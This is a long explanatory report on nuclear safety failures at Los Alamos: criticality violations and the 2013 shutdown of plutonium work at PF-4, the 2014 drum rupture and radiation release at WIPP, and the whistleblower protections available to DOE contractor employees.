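PF-4 had known weaknesses before 2011. In 2005, NNSA found that PF-4's criticality programme relied too much on what individual specialists knew and did not meet DOE's requirements. LANS, the for-profit operator from 2006, promised to write a proper evaluation for every operation. In 2007 it found that the amount of material allowed in some vault rooms could go critical. By mid-2013, according to Winokur, 110 of the 419 plutonium operations at PF-4 still had no evaluation. Many operators worked from the posted limits instead of written procedures, and some of the postings were unclear.

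Bowen said that 12 of the 14 criticality specialists, the people who could have fixed this, left within about 18 months. DOE's expert group found in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

| Date | Qualified specialists at Los Alamos | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 on staff | More than 30 |
| Mid-2013 | 2 full-time and 2 part-time, plus 3 part-time subcontractors | 17 |
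| Fiscal year 2016 | 9 | More than it had |
| February 2017 | 10 | 27 |

The figures come from different reviews, which may have counted differently. According to a later NNSA bulletin, the 2013 team consisted of one junior qualified engineer. By any of these counts, the laboratory had far fewer staff than it needed.

### The halt of June 2013

Four federal safety experts took their concerns to Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head, in mid-2013. She told the Center for Public Integrity that she then phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. He was reluctant because he thought the problems could be fixed while work continued, but he agreed during the call and stopped the work within a day. McMillan declined to be interviewed. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013), written at the time by the Board's representatives,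 does not mention the call and attributes the director's decision of 27 June to problems found in recent reviews. Both accounts could be true, since Miller's experts were worried about the same problems.

Workers could still move plutonium if necessary to make it safe. As they checked the building, they found more violations. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 12, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) described storage drawers with the wrong dimensions and five tanks whose volumes did not match the approved figures, partly because the approvals gave only "nominally" correct sizes. The remaining specialists spent over 85% of their time helping on the floor and reviewing problems at PF-4, so they made little progress on the missing evaluations.

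McMillan told staff that the pause would last less than a year and would not seriously affect their work, but it lasted much longer. *No Timeline Yet for Restart of Operations at LANL Plutonium Facility* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that PF-4 had resumed only some operations as of September 2014. In May 2015 the laboratory had more than 60 unresolved infractions, some of them years old. Hazardous work slowly resumed in 2016. NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, announced in March 2017 that all plutonium activities had resumed, but three months later another NNSA official said that work with plutonium liquids still lacked federal permission.

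The laboratory estimated internally that the halt cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. Los Alamos also missed 29 planned examinations of cores from existing weapons. The Center noted that Los Alamos had made no usable new cores since 2011, but the first two years of that gap came before the halt.

### What the counts of violations mean

The Safety Board's staff counted 16 infractions at PF-4 in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. Government Executive (2014) reported 38 for all of fiscal year 2013. Some of that rise may reflect more careful searching, because the checks before and during the halt uncovered long-standing mistakes.

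The Center wrote in 2017 that Los Alamos had broken the industry's criticality rules three times as often in the previous year as DOE's 23 other nuclear sites combined. The Department of Energy's *2016 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2017) supports this only for faults in the safety programme, such as failing to meet a DOE standard. Los Alamos had 24 of these and the other sites had eight. Los Alamos also had 24 infractions on the work floor, while the other sites had 96, including 60 at the Y-12 uranium plant. None of the work-floor infractions at Los Alamos fell in the two most serious of the report's five categories.

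Los Alamos was still the only site that DOE rated as not meeting expectations, while Y-12 got the top rating. An infraction is a broken rule that someone noticed, but a fault in the programme may mean that the rule itself is wrong or missing, so DOE was reasonable to treat programme faults as more serious. The rating also overstated how much Los Alamos had deteriorated since the previous year, when DOE rated it "adequate but needed improvement". DOE had judged it that year against the lab's own improvement plan, and now judged it against the full requirements.

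### Violations since the restart

In August 2017, a casting crew moved material without using a checklist that the procedure required every time. According to O'Neill in *NNSA*, NNSA said the amount was well within safe limits and there had been no risk of a chain reaction. The laboratory similarly told the Daily Herald, in *Oversight panel*, that its limits were "extremely aggressive". If so, the breach left a large safety margin, but a crew that skips a required checklist might also skip it when the margin is smaller.

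The criticality safety programme that Triad inherited in 2018 still did not comply with DOE and industry standards (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program*, 2018). In February 2021, workers put more fissionable material in a drop box than its posted limit allowed. In May 2023, NNSA issued Triad a preliminary notice of violation for this and three other events in 2021. The others were two water spills and a glovebox breach that contaminated three workers' skin (Wyland, *Los Alamos National Lab contractor cited for 2021 violations*, 2023).

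NNSA called the events serious and cited five violations. ExchangeMonitor (2023) reported that NNSA had already withheld $1.4 million of Triad's fee for 2021, partly because of the events. A second notice, described in the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Triad National Security, LLC* (2023), followed in October 2023. It concerned radioactive material that had escaped from a glovebox, not criticality.

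### Was production pressure to blame?

There is fairly good evidence that production pressure affected PF-4 in general. A 2013 laboratory study found that gloveboxes leaked nearly three times a month and that staff sometimes took chances or rushed to meet deadlines. Later that year, experts the laboratory had hired to guide its reforms listed nine weaknesses in its safety culture and traced them to a "production focus". McMillan said in a 2015 video that the laboratory could only do its job "by doing it safely", and NNSA gave similar assurances, but neither addressed the experts' specific findings.

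The photograph is a poor example of this pressure, although people often cite it as one. The rods were due to stay in the glovebox for a month or more, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory report found no time pressure to photograph them. The laboratory was investigating itself, but it had no obvious reason to invent the lack of time pressure, since that made the lapse look more careless. It blamed weak training and confusion over who could authorise work in a glovebox.

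Bowen said that Charles Anderson, an official from URS, one of the companies in LANS, had told him the laboratory did not need a criticality programme and that URS could make more money by putting its own employees in the specialists' jobs. Anderson did not respond to the Center, and NNSA did not address the allegation. A former senior NNSA official recalled hearing something similar, which makes the allegation more credible, but that recollection is second-hand.

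Profit cannot be the whole explanation. Three years before LANS arrived, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) complained that neither Los Alamos nor Sandia had an approved training plan for its criticality specialists, and the violations continued under Triad. The fee could also encourage safety. For the 2012 fiscal year, NNSA tied part of it to better criticality practices, and Broderick and Davis (2011), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011*, saw "meaningful progress" as a result. But the bonus did not stop the specialists from leaving soon afterwards.

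### Supervisors, specialists and the building

Federal supervision was weak for years. DOE was slow to fill its own criticality posts at Los Alamos in 2003, and in September 2006 Eggenberger (2006), then the Board's chairman, was still asking when NNSA would add a qualified full-time engineer there. A decade later NNSA had one such engineer at the site, which DOE considered too few. In 2015 NNSA proposed fining LANS more than half a million dollars for criticality violations, then dropped the fine. Klotz still insisted that NNSA had held the laboratory accountable. Supervisors did catch some problems. Federal field staff found five of the 15 infractions in early 2013, and federal experts persuaded Miller to act.

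The shortage of specialists is the best-supported explanation for the halt and the slow restart. James McConnell, NNSA's top safety official, said few people want the job, especially somewhere as remote as Los Alamos. An engineer needs about 18 months of training to qualify and up to five years to become proficient. These factors explain why the laboratory struggled to replace its specialists, but most of them had left because they no longer trusted management. They left after the photograph was taken, so their departure cannot have caused what it shows, although the laboratory had already been short of specialists for years.

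The building is also a danger because PF-4 stands in an earthquake zone. The Safety Board has worried that a rare, large earthquake could bring down the roof and throw pieces of plutonium together, and NNSA has spent millions of dollars strengthening the building. The vault has also often been full, which left plutonium stored around the working areas until the laboratory removed nearly a quarter of the stock on the main floor in 2016. Age and crowding make the work harder, but they do not explain why a worker ignored a posted limit.

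### Making new cores

Los Alamos now has to handle more plutonium because Congress wants new weapon cores. In 2017 GAO disclosed an internal NNSA forecast that the laboratory would reach 30 cores a year two or three years after the 2026 target. Work at the site has since sped up.

In May 2026, workers on a training exercise found that the containers for liquids in one glovebox were too large. Their combined volume was 6.62 litres against a limit of 6.6, and one container was 2.84 litres against a limit of 2.2. The problem had lasted about two months because earlier inspections had left out a container of cleaning solution and the volume of an outer container that stored smaller vials. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) records it as an infraction of the lowest risk level. One container was 29% over its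 limit, slightly more than the reported excess in 2011, but this event was much less serious, since the seriousness of a breach depends heavily on which other controls are still in place.

The same inspectors were more worried about NNSA's field office, which had only about 75% of its target staff. The office expected to lose several more people within months, many of whom helped oversee Triad's safety. That target was also out of date because it did not account for the faster pace of work. NNSA was setting priorities based on risk and available staff.

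NNSA approved a new safety analysis for PF-4 in February 2026, and Triad moved early to adopt a part of it that reduces the earthquake requirements for gloveboxes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026). The old requirements may have been stricter than necessary, but outsiders will find that harder to judge while DOE restricts what the Safety Board can see.

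On 15 June a fire broke out in a PF-4 glovebox during a furnace test. Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reported that the test used no nuclear material and that nobody had published a cause by late July.

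## The 2014 radiation release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

Recovering plutonium creates radioactive waste, and Los Alamos sends much of it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in southeastern New Mexico. One of the laboratory's drums burst open there on 14 February 2014. Two operators and a subcontractor had packed or checked the drum under the supervision of two federal offices, but none of the five stopped a mixture of fuel and oxidiser from going underground.

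The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a mine in salt about 2,150 feet below the desert near Carlsbad. Waste disposal began there in 1999 (Staffo 2016, *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Investigations*). The waste contains plutonium and similar elements, and the salt should slowly close around it. Nuclear Waste Partnership ran WIPP in 2014. Two of the firms behind it, URS and Babcock & Wilcox, were also partners in LANS, which then ran Los Alamos.

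### From clay to wheat

Los Alamos recovers plutonium from scrap by dissolving the scrap in nitric acid. Evaporating the used acid leaves nitrate salts, which the laboratory had kept in drums for decades. Some drums also held acidic liquid. WIPP does not accept liquid waste, so workers had to open these drums in a glovebox, soak up the liquid and repack the waste.

Nitrate salts are oxidisers, which means they supply oxygen to a fire, as the nitrate in gunpowder does for the charcoal. In 2012 a Los Alamos team that advised on difficult waste recommended mixing the salts with at least one and a half times their volume of zeolite, an absorbent mineral that cannot burn. Earlier tests had shown that enough inert material would stop the salts from feeding a fire.

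The laboratory rewrote its glovebox procedure that August. The new text called for "an organic" absorbent but gave zeolite, which is inorganic, as an example. A common explanation is that somebody misheard "inorganic" in a meeting. A chemist reviewing the procedure would probably have noticed the contradiction.

EnergySolutions, which LANS had hired to repackage the waste, followed the wording and used Swheat Scoop, a cat litter made from wheat. The litter added fuel to an oxidiser, though the workers believed they were making the waste safer.

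### Seventy-two days in a drum

Workers packed drum 68660 on 4 December 2013. Besides nitrate salts and wheat litter, it contained acidic liquid that they had treated with an organic neutraliser. The drum went underground at the end of January and burst two weeks later.

DOE's technical assessment team, which drew its experts from several national laboratories, concluded in 2015 that the drum's chemically incompatible contents had reacted. The nitrates and acid oxidised the wheat, which released heat and gas. Chemical reactions speed up as they get warmer, so the mixture produced heat faster and faster. The drum's heat loss rose only in proportion to the temperature difference between the drum and the surrounding air. Above a certain temperature, the contents produced heat faster than the drum could lose it, causing thermal runaway.

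The gas forced the drum's lid open. Hot material sprayed out, damaged the packaging on nearby containers and carried plutonium and americium into the air. A truck had caught fire elsewhere in the mine nine days earlier, but the investigators did not blame that fire for the burst drum.

The first stage of the heating remains unexplained. Experiments at Los Alamos suggested that the salts and wheat litter had to reach about 160°C before a runaway reaction would begin, even with the neutraliser present. The mine is far cooler than that, so something else must have warmed the drum first. Slower reactions involving the acid or metals in the waste may have done so.

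Pressure may also have been important. The *Waste Control Specialists Technical Review Team Report* concerns similar drums that Los Alamos had sent to a company's site in Texas. The reviewers' model predicted no runaway reaction at WIPP's usual temperatures as long as pressure could not build up inside the drums. But the reviewers did not know why pressure had built up in drum 68660, which made it hard to design precautions for the other drums. The model also predicted that the drums would still contain most of their reactive ingredients after eight years.

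The wheat litter made the accident possible but cannot fully explain it, because Los Alamos had packed hundreds of drums in a similar way and only one burst.

### The checks that missed it

DOE's Inspector General found in September 2014 that Los Alamos had departed from the technical guidance for treating nitrate salts. The laboratory had a process for reviewing changes to procedures, but no specialist who understood the chemistry reviewed the new text. Its managers also failed to recognise that the work might violate its state hazardous-waste permit.

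The workers treating the waste saw foam and yellow smoke, and DOE's investigators reported that supervisors told those who raised concerns to wait until the reaction died down. A supervisor who knew how nitrates react with organic material would have had good reason to stop the job.

Los Alamos was also working to a deadline. After a wildfire threatened the laboratory in 2011, New Mexico wanted the waste removed before another fire, and DOE agreed to remove 3,706 cubic metres of waste stored above ground by 30 June 2014. The deadline addressed a real danger, but it also gave managers a strong reason to avoid delays. That pressure helps explain why nobody stopped work when the waste began to smoke, but not the choice of absorbent, since zeolite would have been just as quick to pour.

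Before a drum left Los Alamos, staff from Nuclear Waste Partnership had to certify that it met WIPP's rules. They measured its radioactivity and X-rayed it for liquids and forbidden objects, but relied largely on the laboratory's records for its chemistry. The inspectors were therefore independent but depended on information from the company they were inspecting. The two operators also had owners in common, although there is no public evidence that this made the inspectors lenient.

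### The night of the release

The accident happened at 11:14 p.m., according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). Nobody was underground. An air monitor near the waste detected the radiation, and the ventilation system automatically reduced the airflow and switched to filters.

Some air bypassed the filters through two leaking dampers, movable plates that control where the exhaust goes. Staff sealed the dampers with foam in March. Managers did not tell people to shelter indoors until about ten hours after the alarm sounded, by which time the day shift had arrived.

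Tests found low-level contamination in 21 workers, according to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*. DOE estimated that none of them would receive more than 10 millirem, roughly the dose from a chest X-ray and 1/500 of the yearly limit for radiation workers. It estimated that any dose to a member of the public would be less than 1 millirem. CEMRC, a monitoring centre in Carlsbad that analysed air and other samples independently of the operator, also described the release as small.

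The doses could easily have been higher. WIPP was relying on a single working monitor to detect a release from that part of the mine. If it had failed, the fans would have kept blowing unfiltered air and radioactive dust out of the mine at their normal rate of about 425,000 cubic feet a minute, compared with 60,000 through the filters. People also could have been standing near the drum when it burst if DOE had not suspended waste disposal after the truck fire.

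### Reopening the mine

WIPP began burying waste again in January 2017, almost three years after the release, and shipments from other DOE sites resumed that April. WIPP could still work only slowly, because the filters limited the airflow and miners running diesel machinery need plenty of fresh air.

The cost depends mainly on what one counts:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
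| DOE's 2014 recovery plan | $242 million | Cleaning and repairs needed to restart limited disposal |
| GAO's 2016 review | About $64 million more than planned | Overrun on the restart |
| Los Angeles Times, 2016 | $640 million | Increase in the operator's contract |
| Los Angeles Times, 2016 | About $2 billion | The contract increase, plus keeping WIPP open for seven more years |

The $2 billion estimate is the least certain because it assumes that the lost time will extend the life of the mine by seven years, at about $200 million a year. DOE's plan understates the cost because it left out the permanent new ventilation system, the ordinary cost of running the mine while it buried no waste, and the other laboratories' costs of storing waste they could no longer send to WIPP.

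By 2022, the estimated cost of the new ventilation system had grown from $288 million to about $486 million. Only part of that cost is due to the accident, since WIPP also needed more air for future mining.

New Mexico proposed $54.4 million in fines in December 2014, about $36.6 million for violations at Los Alamos and the rest for violations at WIPP. In the settlement, DOE instead agreed to fund about $73 million of projects in the state. The largest was $34 million for roads around WIPP. Other money went to roads and water systems at Los Alamos, emergency services and outside reviews of whether the sites were complying with their permits. New Mexico got more than it had first demanded, but some of the money improved DOE's own transport routes.

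### Who was accountable?

The U.S. Department of Energy split its investigation in two because nobody could safely enter the mine at first. The first report, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covers the release into the atmosphere and the response at WIPP. The second, published in April 2015, traced the drum to Los Alamos.

In 2014 the investigators blamed both Nuclear Waste Partnership, which operated WIPP, and the DOE field office in Carlsbad for a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard". The operator had let equipment and safety programmes deteriorate, and the field office had failed to make the company fix the problems. Federal officials had also approved a safety analysis that gave too little weight to the ventilation and air monitors that WIPP would need in a release.

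The second investigation also found shortcomings in both contractor and federal processes and concluded that the release was preventable, as World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015) reported. It found that LANS had failed to carry out the terms of its waste permit and Carlsbad's instructions on absorbents, and that NNSA's field office at Los Alamos and the officials in Carlsbad had not made sure that LANS had a sound procedure or reviewed it properly.

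DOE was investigating itself, so one might expect it to have gone easy on its own officials. It did not do so in its findings. The sanctions were much less even:

| Organisation | Its part in the accident | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| EnergySolutions | Packed the drum | No announced fine from DOE or New Mexico |
| LANS | Wrote the procedure and supervised EnergySolutions | Lost about $57 million in fees, and later the contract |
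| Nuclear Waste Partnership | Certified the drum and ran WIPP | Lost most of its award fee for the year but kept the contract until 2023 |
| NNSA's Los Alamos field office | Supervised LANS | Lost responsibility for the laboratory's old waste |
| DOE's Carlsbad field office | Supervised WIPP and its rules on accepting waste | Kept its role |

LANS received a little over $6 million of the roughly $63 million it could have earned for 2014. This was a severe penalty for an M&O contract, and far more than DOE could have collected through an ordinary fine. In February 2016 federal officials cited both operators for breaking nuclear safety rules but proposed no fines, because they had already cut the operators' fees. That was reasonable for LANS, given the size of its cut, but it meant that the operators paid nothing beyond the profit they had failed to earn.

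Taxpayers paid most of the bill. Even by DOE's original estimate, restarting WIPP cost more than four times what LANS lost. Nuclear Waste Partnership ran WIPP under a cost-reimbursement contract, so the government also paid it to clean up an accident for which the investigators held the company partly responsible.

The chain of contractors made it easier for each organisation to assume that another had done the difficult check. EnergySolutions could say that it followed a LANS procedure. LANS could say that Nuclear Waste Partnership had certified the drum, and Nuclear Waste Partnership could say that it had relied on records from Los Alamos. The federal offices had a similar problem, because the Carlsbad office had the expertise on what WIPP could safely accept, but NNSA supervised the laboratory that packed the waste.

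A single contractor might still have made the same mistake, because the error began inside one laboratory, which wrote the wrong procedure despite receiving the right advice from its own staff. A second organisation could have caught the error if someone there had been responsible for checking whether the ingredients would react. WIPP's rules required several organisations to handle the paperwork but gave none of them a strong enough duty to check the chemistry for itself.

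### What changed afterwards

DOE tightened its rules on which waste WIPP would accept and required laboratories to examine chemical compatibility more carefully. WIPP closed off the area with the burst drum and another that held similar waste. Staff at Los Alamos cooled the remaining drums to slow any reaction, then opened them in 2017 and mixed the contents with water and zeolite.

DOE also asked for an outside review of the accident. *WIPP Site Incident Independent Review (WSIIR) Team* records how the team's eight members examined the earlier investigations, the laboratory's drum tests and the plans for treating the remaining waste. Their review gave DOE a check on conclusions that had come mostly from its own staff and laboratories.

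The largest organisational change was at Los Alamos. In 2015 DOE began transferring responsibility for the old waste there from NNSA to its Office of Environmental Management. That headquarters office also oversees WIPP, so it now supervises both the preparation of old waste at Los Alamos and its disposal. Newport News Nuclear BWXT took over the cleanup from LANS in 2018. Triad and NNSA remain responsible for new waste from plutonium production, so Los Alamos now has two contractors preparing waste for WIPP instead of one.

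Later events suggest that DOE fixed the specific mistake more thoroughly than the underlying weakness. WIPP has not reported another burst drum underground since it reopened, but in April 2018 four drums of repackaged waste overheated and lost their lids at DOE's Idaho site. Nobody was hurt. These drums held different chemicals from the 2014 drum, but staff had again repacked old waste without fully understanding how it might react.

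In 2020, six years after drum 68660 burst, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that safety analyses at several Los Alamos facilities still did not properly account for violent chemical reactions in waste drums. The laboratory had a new operator by then. In February 2021, workers at PF-4 saw sparks come from a drum containing titanium waste and evacuated the area. The incident injured no one and released no radiation, but it involved the hazard the Board had just described. DOE revised its national standard for analysing the dangers of such waste later that year.

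## Protection for contractor employees who report wrongdoing

The Los Alamos workers who raised concerns about smoking waste before the 2014 accident would have had some legal protection if they had taken their complaint further, but less than federal employees have.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the main statute for federal whistleblowers, covers federal agencies' employees and job applicants. Federal personnel law generally counts someone as an employee only if a federal official appointed them, so the Act does not cover the staff at Los Alamos, who are hired by Triad. A federal employee who suffers retaliation can ask the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, to investigate and to seek a temporary halt to a dismissal. Contractor employees have to choose among several other programmes instead.

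### One engineer, three routes

Suppose an engineer at PF-4 discovers that her group has been signing off on ventilation alarm tests that nobody carried out. She tells her manager, then NNSA's field office. Two months later Triad dismisses her and says it is reorganising the group.

A contractor employee who reports wrongdoing could use any of three protections. DOE's own programme, Part 708, is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, covers nuclear employers. Section 4712 of the public contracts law, in the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal*, covers employees of most federal contractors.

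| | Part 708 | Section 211 | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she may report | Substantial violations of law, specific dangers to health or safety, fraud, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority | Violations of the Atomic Energy Act or the Energy Reorganization Act | Much the same as Part 708, mostly in connection with a federal contract |
| To whom | Her employer, a higher-tier contractor, DOE, Congress, other officials who oversee the site | Her employer, Congress, an official proceeding | A responsible person at her employer, Congress, an inspector general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, a court |
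| Deadline for complaining of retaliation | 90 days | 180 days | Three years |
| Who decides | DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals | The Labor Department | The head of the agency, after its inspector general investigates |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs, other relief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Trial in court | None | If there is no final decision after a year | After a refusal, or usually after 210 days without an order |

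The burden of proof is the same under all three and favours the employee. The engineer has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. Triad must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Under Part 708, the engineer first has to complete any grievance procedure Triad has, or wait 150 days without getting a decision. The 90-day filing period stops running in the meantime. She then files her complaint with the head of NNSA's field office, which sends a copy to Triad, so she cannot stay anonymous. The field office supervises Triad and may have missed the fake tests, but it can dismiss her complaint itself, although she can appeal.

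If the complaint is not dismissed, the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) appoints an investigator, who has 60 days to report. An OHA administrative judge holds a hearing within the next 90 days, with sworn witnesses and cross-examination, and rules within about 60 days of receiving the transcript. If nobody missed a deadline, the engineer would have a decision about nine months after filing, but DOE can extend its own deadlines, and she gains no rights if it misses them. Either side could appeal the decision to the head of OHA.

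If she wins, the judge can order Triad to take her back while an appeal is pending, but can't order it to pay her anything until the appeal is over. If Triad refuses to obey a final order, the contracting officer can disallow some of its costs or end the contract. If she loses, she pays her own lawyer.

Under section 211, she complains to the Labor Department. Her report qualifies because it concerns nuclear safety rules that DOE made under the Atomic Energy Act, and because DOE indemnifies Triad for nuclear accidents. A colleague who reported a wasteful building contract would not qualify. The Labor Department is supposed to finish its investigation in 30 days and issue an order within 90. If it has not made a final decision after a year, she can take the case to a federal court, which considers it from the beginning.

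Under Section 4712, she can complain to DOE's Inspector General, who has 180 days to report, or up to 360 if she agrees to an extension. The Energy Secretary then has 30 days to grant or refuse a remedy. If the Secretary refuses, the employee has two years to sue, and either side can ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights. Triad also could not excuse the dismissal by showing that an NNSA official had asked for it, unless the official had the authority to give a binding order and did so. This rule matters because federal officials work closely with the contractor's managers at the laboratory.

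Part 708 is the only one of the three that covers refusing dangerous work in general. Section 211 protects a refusal only if the work would violate the nuclear statutes. Under Part 708, an employee can refuse because of a reasonable fear of serious injury. The employee must first ask the employer to remove the danger, and must report the danger within 30 days of refusing.

The engineer generally cannot use more than one route for the same facts, because DOE will dismiss a Part 708 complaint from someone who is pursuing another legal remedy. On paper, section 4712 looks best for her because it has the longest deadline and the clearest path to a jury, but it depends on an overworked Inspector General for the first six months or more. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 33 new whistleblower matters between October 2025 and March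 2026. The office closed 43 in that period, 42 of them by letter, and substantiated one allegation of retaliation. These figures don't show how many complaints had merit, since a letter can close a matter for several reasons, and they don't separate contractors' employees from federal ones.

### When the information is secret

The engineer's position is weaker if the evidence is classified. Part 708 bars a complaint if the employee improperly disclosed classified information while making the report, and Section 4712 gives no right to disclose it. She could show the test records to a DOE official who had the right clearance and needed to see them. If she emailed them to a member of Congress over an ordinary network, she could lose her Part 708 claim, and perhaps face prosecution, even if she was right about the alarm.

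The 1999 law that created NNSA also set up a separate whistleblower programme, at 42 U.S.C. 7239, for federal and contractor employees who do defence work for DOE. They may take classified evidence of lawbreaking, false statements to Congress or gross mismanagement to the Inspector General, the FBI, or members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee DOE. They must protect the information when they do. OHA investigates complaints of retaliation, and the Energy Secretary can order a contractor to remedy it.

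Officials can also retaliate by taking away an employee's clearance. If NNSA suspended the engineer's clearance, Triad could dismiss her because she could no longer enter PF-4. She could ask for a DOE hearing on whether she was a security risk. A separate law, which Congress extended to contractors' employees in 2018, forbids officials to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. She would have 90 days to appeal within DOE and could then ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general. A court would be unlikely to help her, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch.

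James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in 2013 in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it, but officials later claimed that it contained classified information. The laboratory laid him off in July 2014, citing budget cuts, but Doyle believed it was punishment. His article stated an opinion about policy, which the whistleblower rules do not clearly protect. But an employee with evidence of wrongdoing could also be accused of disclosing secrets, even after following the review procedure as Doyle did.

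### GAO's review

*Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (GAO, 2016) examined how these protections worked in practice. GAO reviewed DOE's assessments of safety culture, analysed 87 whistleblower case files, and interviewed officials at DOE headquarters and ten of its largest sites.

Independent reviews of whether DOE contractors' employees felt free to speak up found problems, and GAO considered those reviews sound. Many of the contractors' self-assessments found fewer problems, but they used poor methods and overstated how open the workplaces were. In some surveys, only about 5% of staff responded. Contractor officials told GAO that some employees doubted the surveys were anonymous, which would have made the most worried people the least likely to answer. DOE nonetheless planned no more independent reviews and meant to rely on the contractors. Diane LoFaro, who helped lead GAO's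 work, made this her main criticism in the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

GAO also found that employees would struggle to use Part 708 without a lawyer, because they had to file motions and argue before a judge. In one case, DOE dismissed a complaint for being too vague. The employee supplied details on appeal, but DOE treated them as a new version of events and rejected the appeal.

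DOE had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in twenty years. In 2013 it concluded that it had no authority to enforce an important part of its policy against nuclear safety retaliation, although it had enforced it before. GAO's other evidence makes it hard to believe that there were so few notices because retaliation was rare. One contractor employee told GAO, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them," as quoted in POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*. Officials also told GAO about cases where DOE did little or nothing after managers intimidated employees, and about a subcontractor that lost its work after reporting safety concerns.

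DOE agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations and said it would take steps towards part of the sixth. GAO now counts four as implemented:

| Recommendation | What DOE has done | GAO's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Measure independently whether staff feel free to speak up | Checked the quality of contractors' surveys, with a report on lessons due in 2026 | Partially addressed |
| Protect the independence of contractors' complaint offices | Issued a new order in 2019 and a checklist for reviewing the offices | Implemented |
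| Evaluate the trial version of section 4712 | Reviewed it without finding out which contractors had not adopted it, or why | Not implemented |
| Write the ban on nuclear safety retaliation into enforceable rules | Changed its rules in January 2017 so that it can fine contractors for it | Implemented |
| Look for proven cases of retaliation | Began quarterly reviews of Labor Department complaints and court decisions | Implemented |
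| Define a "chilled" workplace, where people are afraid to speak, and penalties for creating one | Revised its safety policy in 2018 | Implemented |

The power to fine contractors is the most useful of these changes. The last verdict looks generous. GAO had complained that DOE did not define evidence of a chilled workplace, but by GAO's own account the revised policy mostly consists of instructions to organisations to let people speak freely and references to tools DOE already had. The unfinished evaluation of section 4712 matters less than it might seem, because Congress made the law permanent in December 2016, although GAO describes the trial programme as having expired.

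Hanford Challenge (2016), a group that monitors the Hanford site in Washington State, thought GAO's recommendations were useless because they relied on DOE to reform itself. It wanted Congress to add punitive damages and let employees go straight to a jury. DOE's later record gives the group's view some support, since the most important recommendation, for independent measurement, is still open after ten years.

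### Walter Tamosaitis and Sandra Black

Walter Tamosaitis was a senior engineer on the plant at Hanford that is meant to turn radioactive waste into glass. He worked for URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel at the plant and a partner in the company then running Los Alamos. In the summer of 2010 he submitted a list of about 50 unresolved technical problems. He was particularly worried that poor mixing in the plant's tanks could let plutonium settle or flammable gas build up.

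Within days he was off the project. URS kept him on its payroll but moved him to a basement office with little to do. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which investigated and in June 2011 formally recommended that DOE repair the project's safety culture. In 2012, unresolved technical problems, including mixing, led DOE to halt construction on much of the building he was worried about.

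His legal case took much longer. He complained to the Labor Department under section 211 in July 2010 and sued in federal court after more than a year without a decision. The judge ruled against him in 2012 without a trial. URS laid him off in October 2013, after 44 years with the company and its predecessors. In March 2014 an appeals court revived his claim against URS and held that he had a constitutional right to a jury. URS's new owner, AECOM, settled in August 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

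The settlement was large, but it came five years after he left the project, and he never returned to the work. A younger engineer with a mortgage might have given up before then. The settlement depended on his right to go to court after a year, because the Labor Department had far exceeded its 90-day deadline.

Sandra Black ran the employee concerns programme at Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the company that operates the Savannah River Site. Employees brought her complaints that they did not want to take to their managers. GAO interviewed her for its review. The company dismissed her in January 2015 and denied retaliating against her. GAO's report includes the case of a contractor employee who was "terminated allegedly because she cooperated with GAO", and Black spoke at the press conference about the report. GAO did not rule on the allegation. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her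 position was awkward because she investigated complaints about a company that could fire her.

DOE responds that several checks protect the programmes' independence. Its new order requires contractors to report on the programmes every six months. DOE's reviewers must also check that a contractor keeps its programme separate from line managers, human resources and lawyers. DOE lets the contractor decide where the programme sits within the company, because DOE orders are supposed to set goals and leave the methods to the contractor. Employees can take their concerns to DOE's own programme instead. This is a fair defence of the design, but someone in Black's job still depends on the contractor for a salary.

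### Who pays for the lawyers

An employee who complains of retaliation pays their own lawyer unless they win or settle, but the contractor can often use government money for its defense. DOE's purchasing rules let a contracting officer reimburse the contractor's legal costs during a whistleblower case, then decide at the end which costs the government should bear. A contractor that loses may have to repay the money, but the reimbursements help it afford to continue the case until then.

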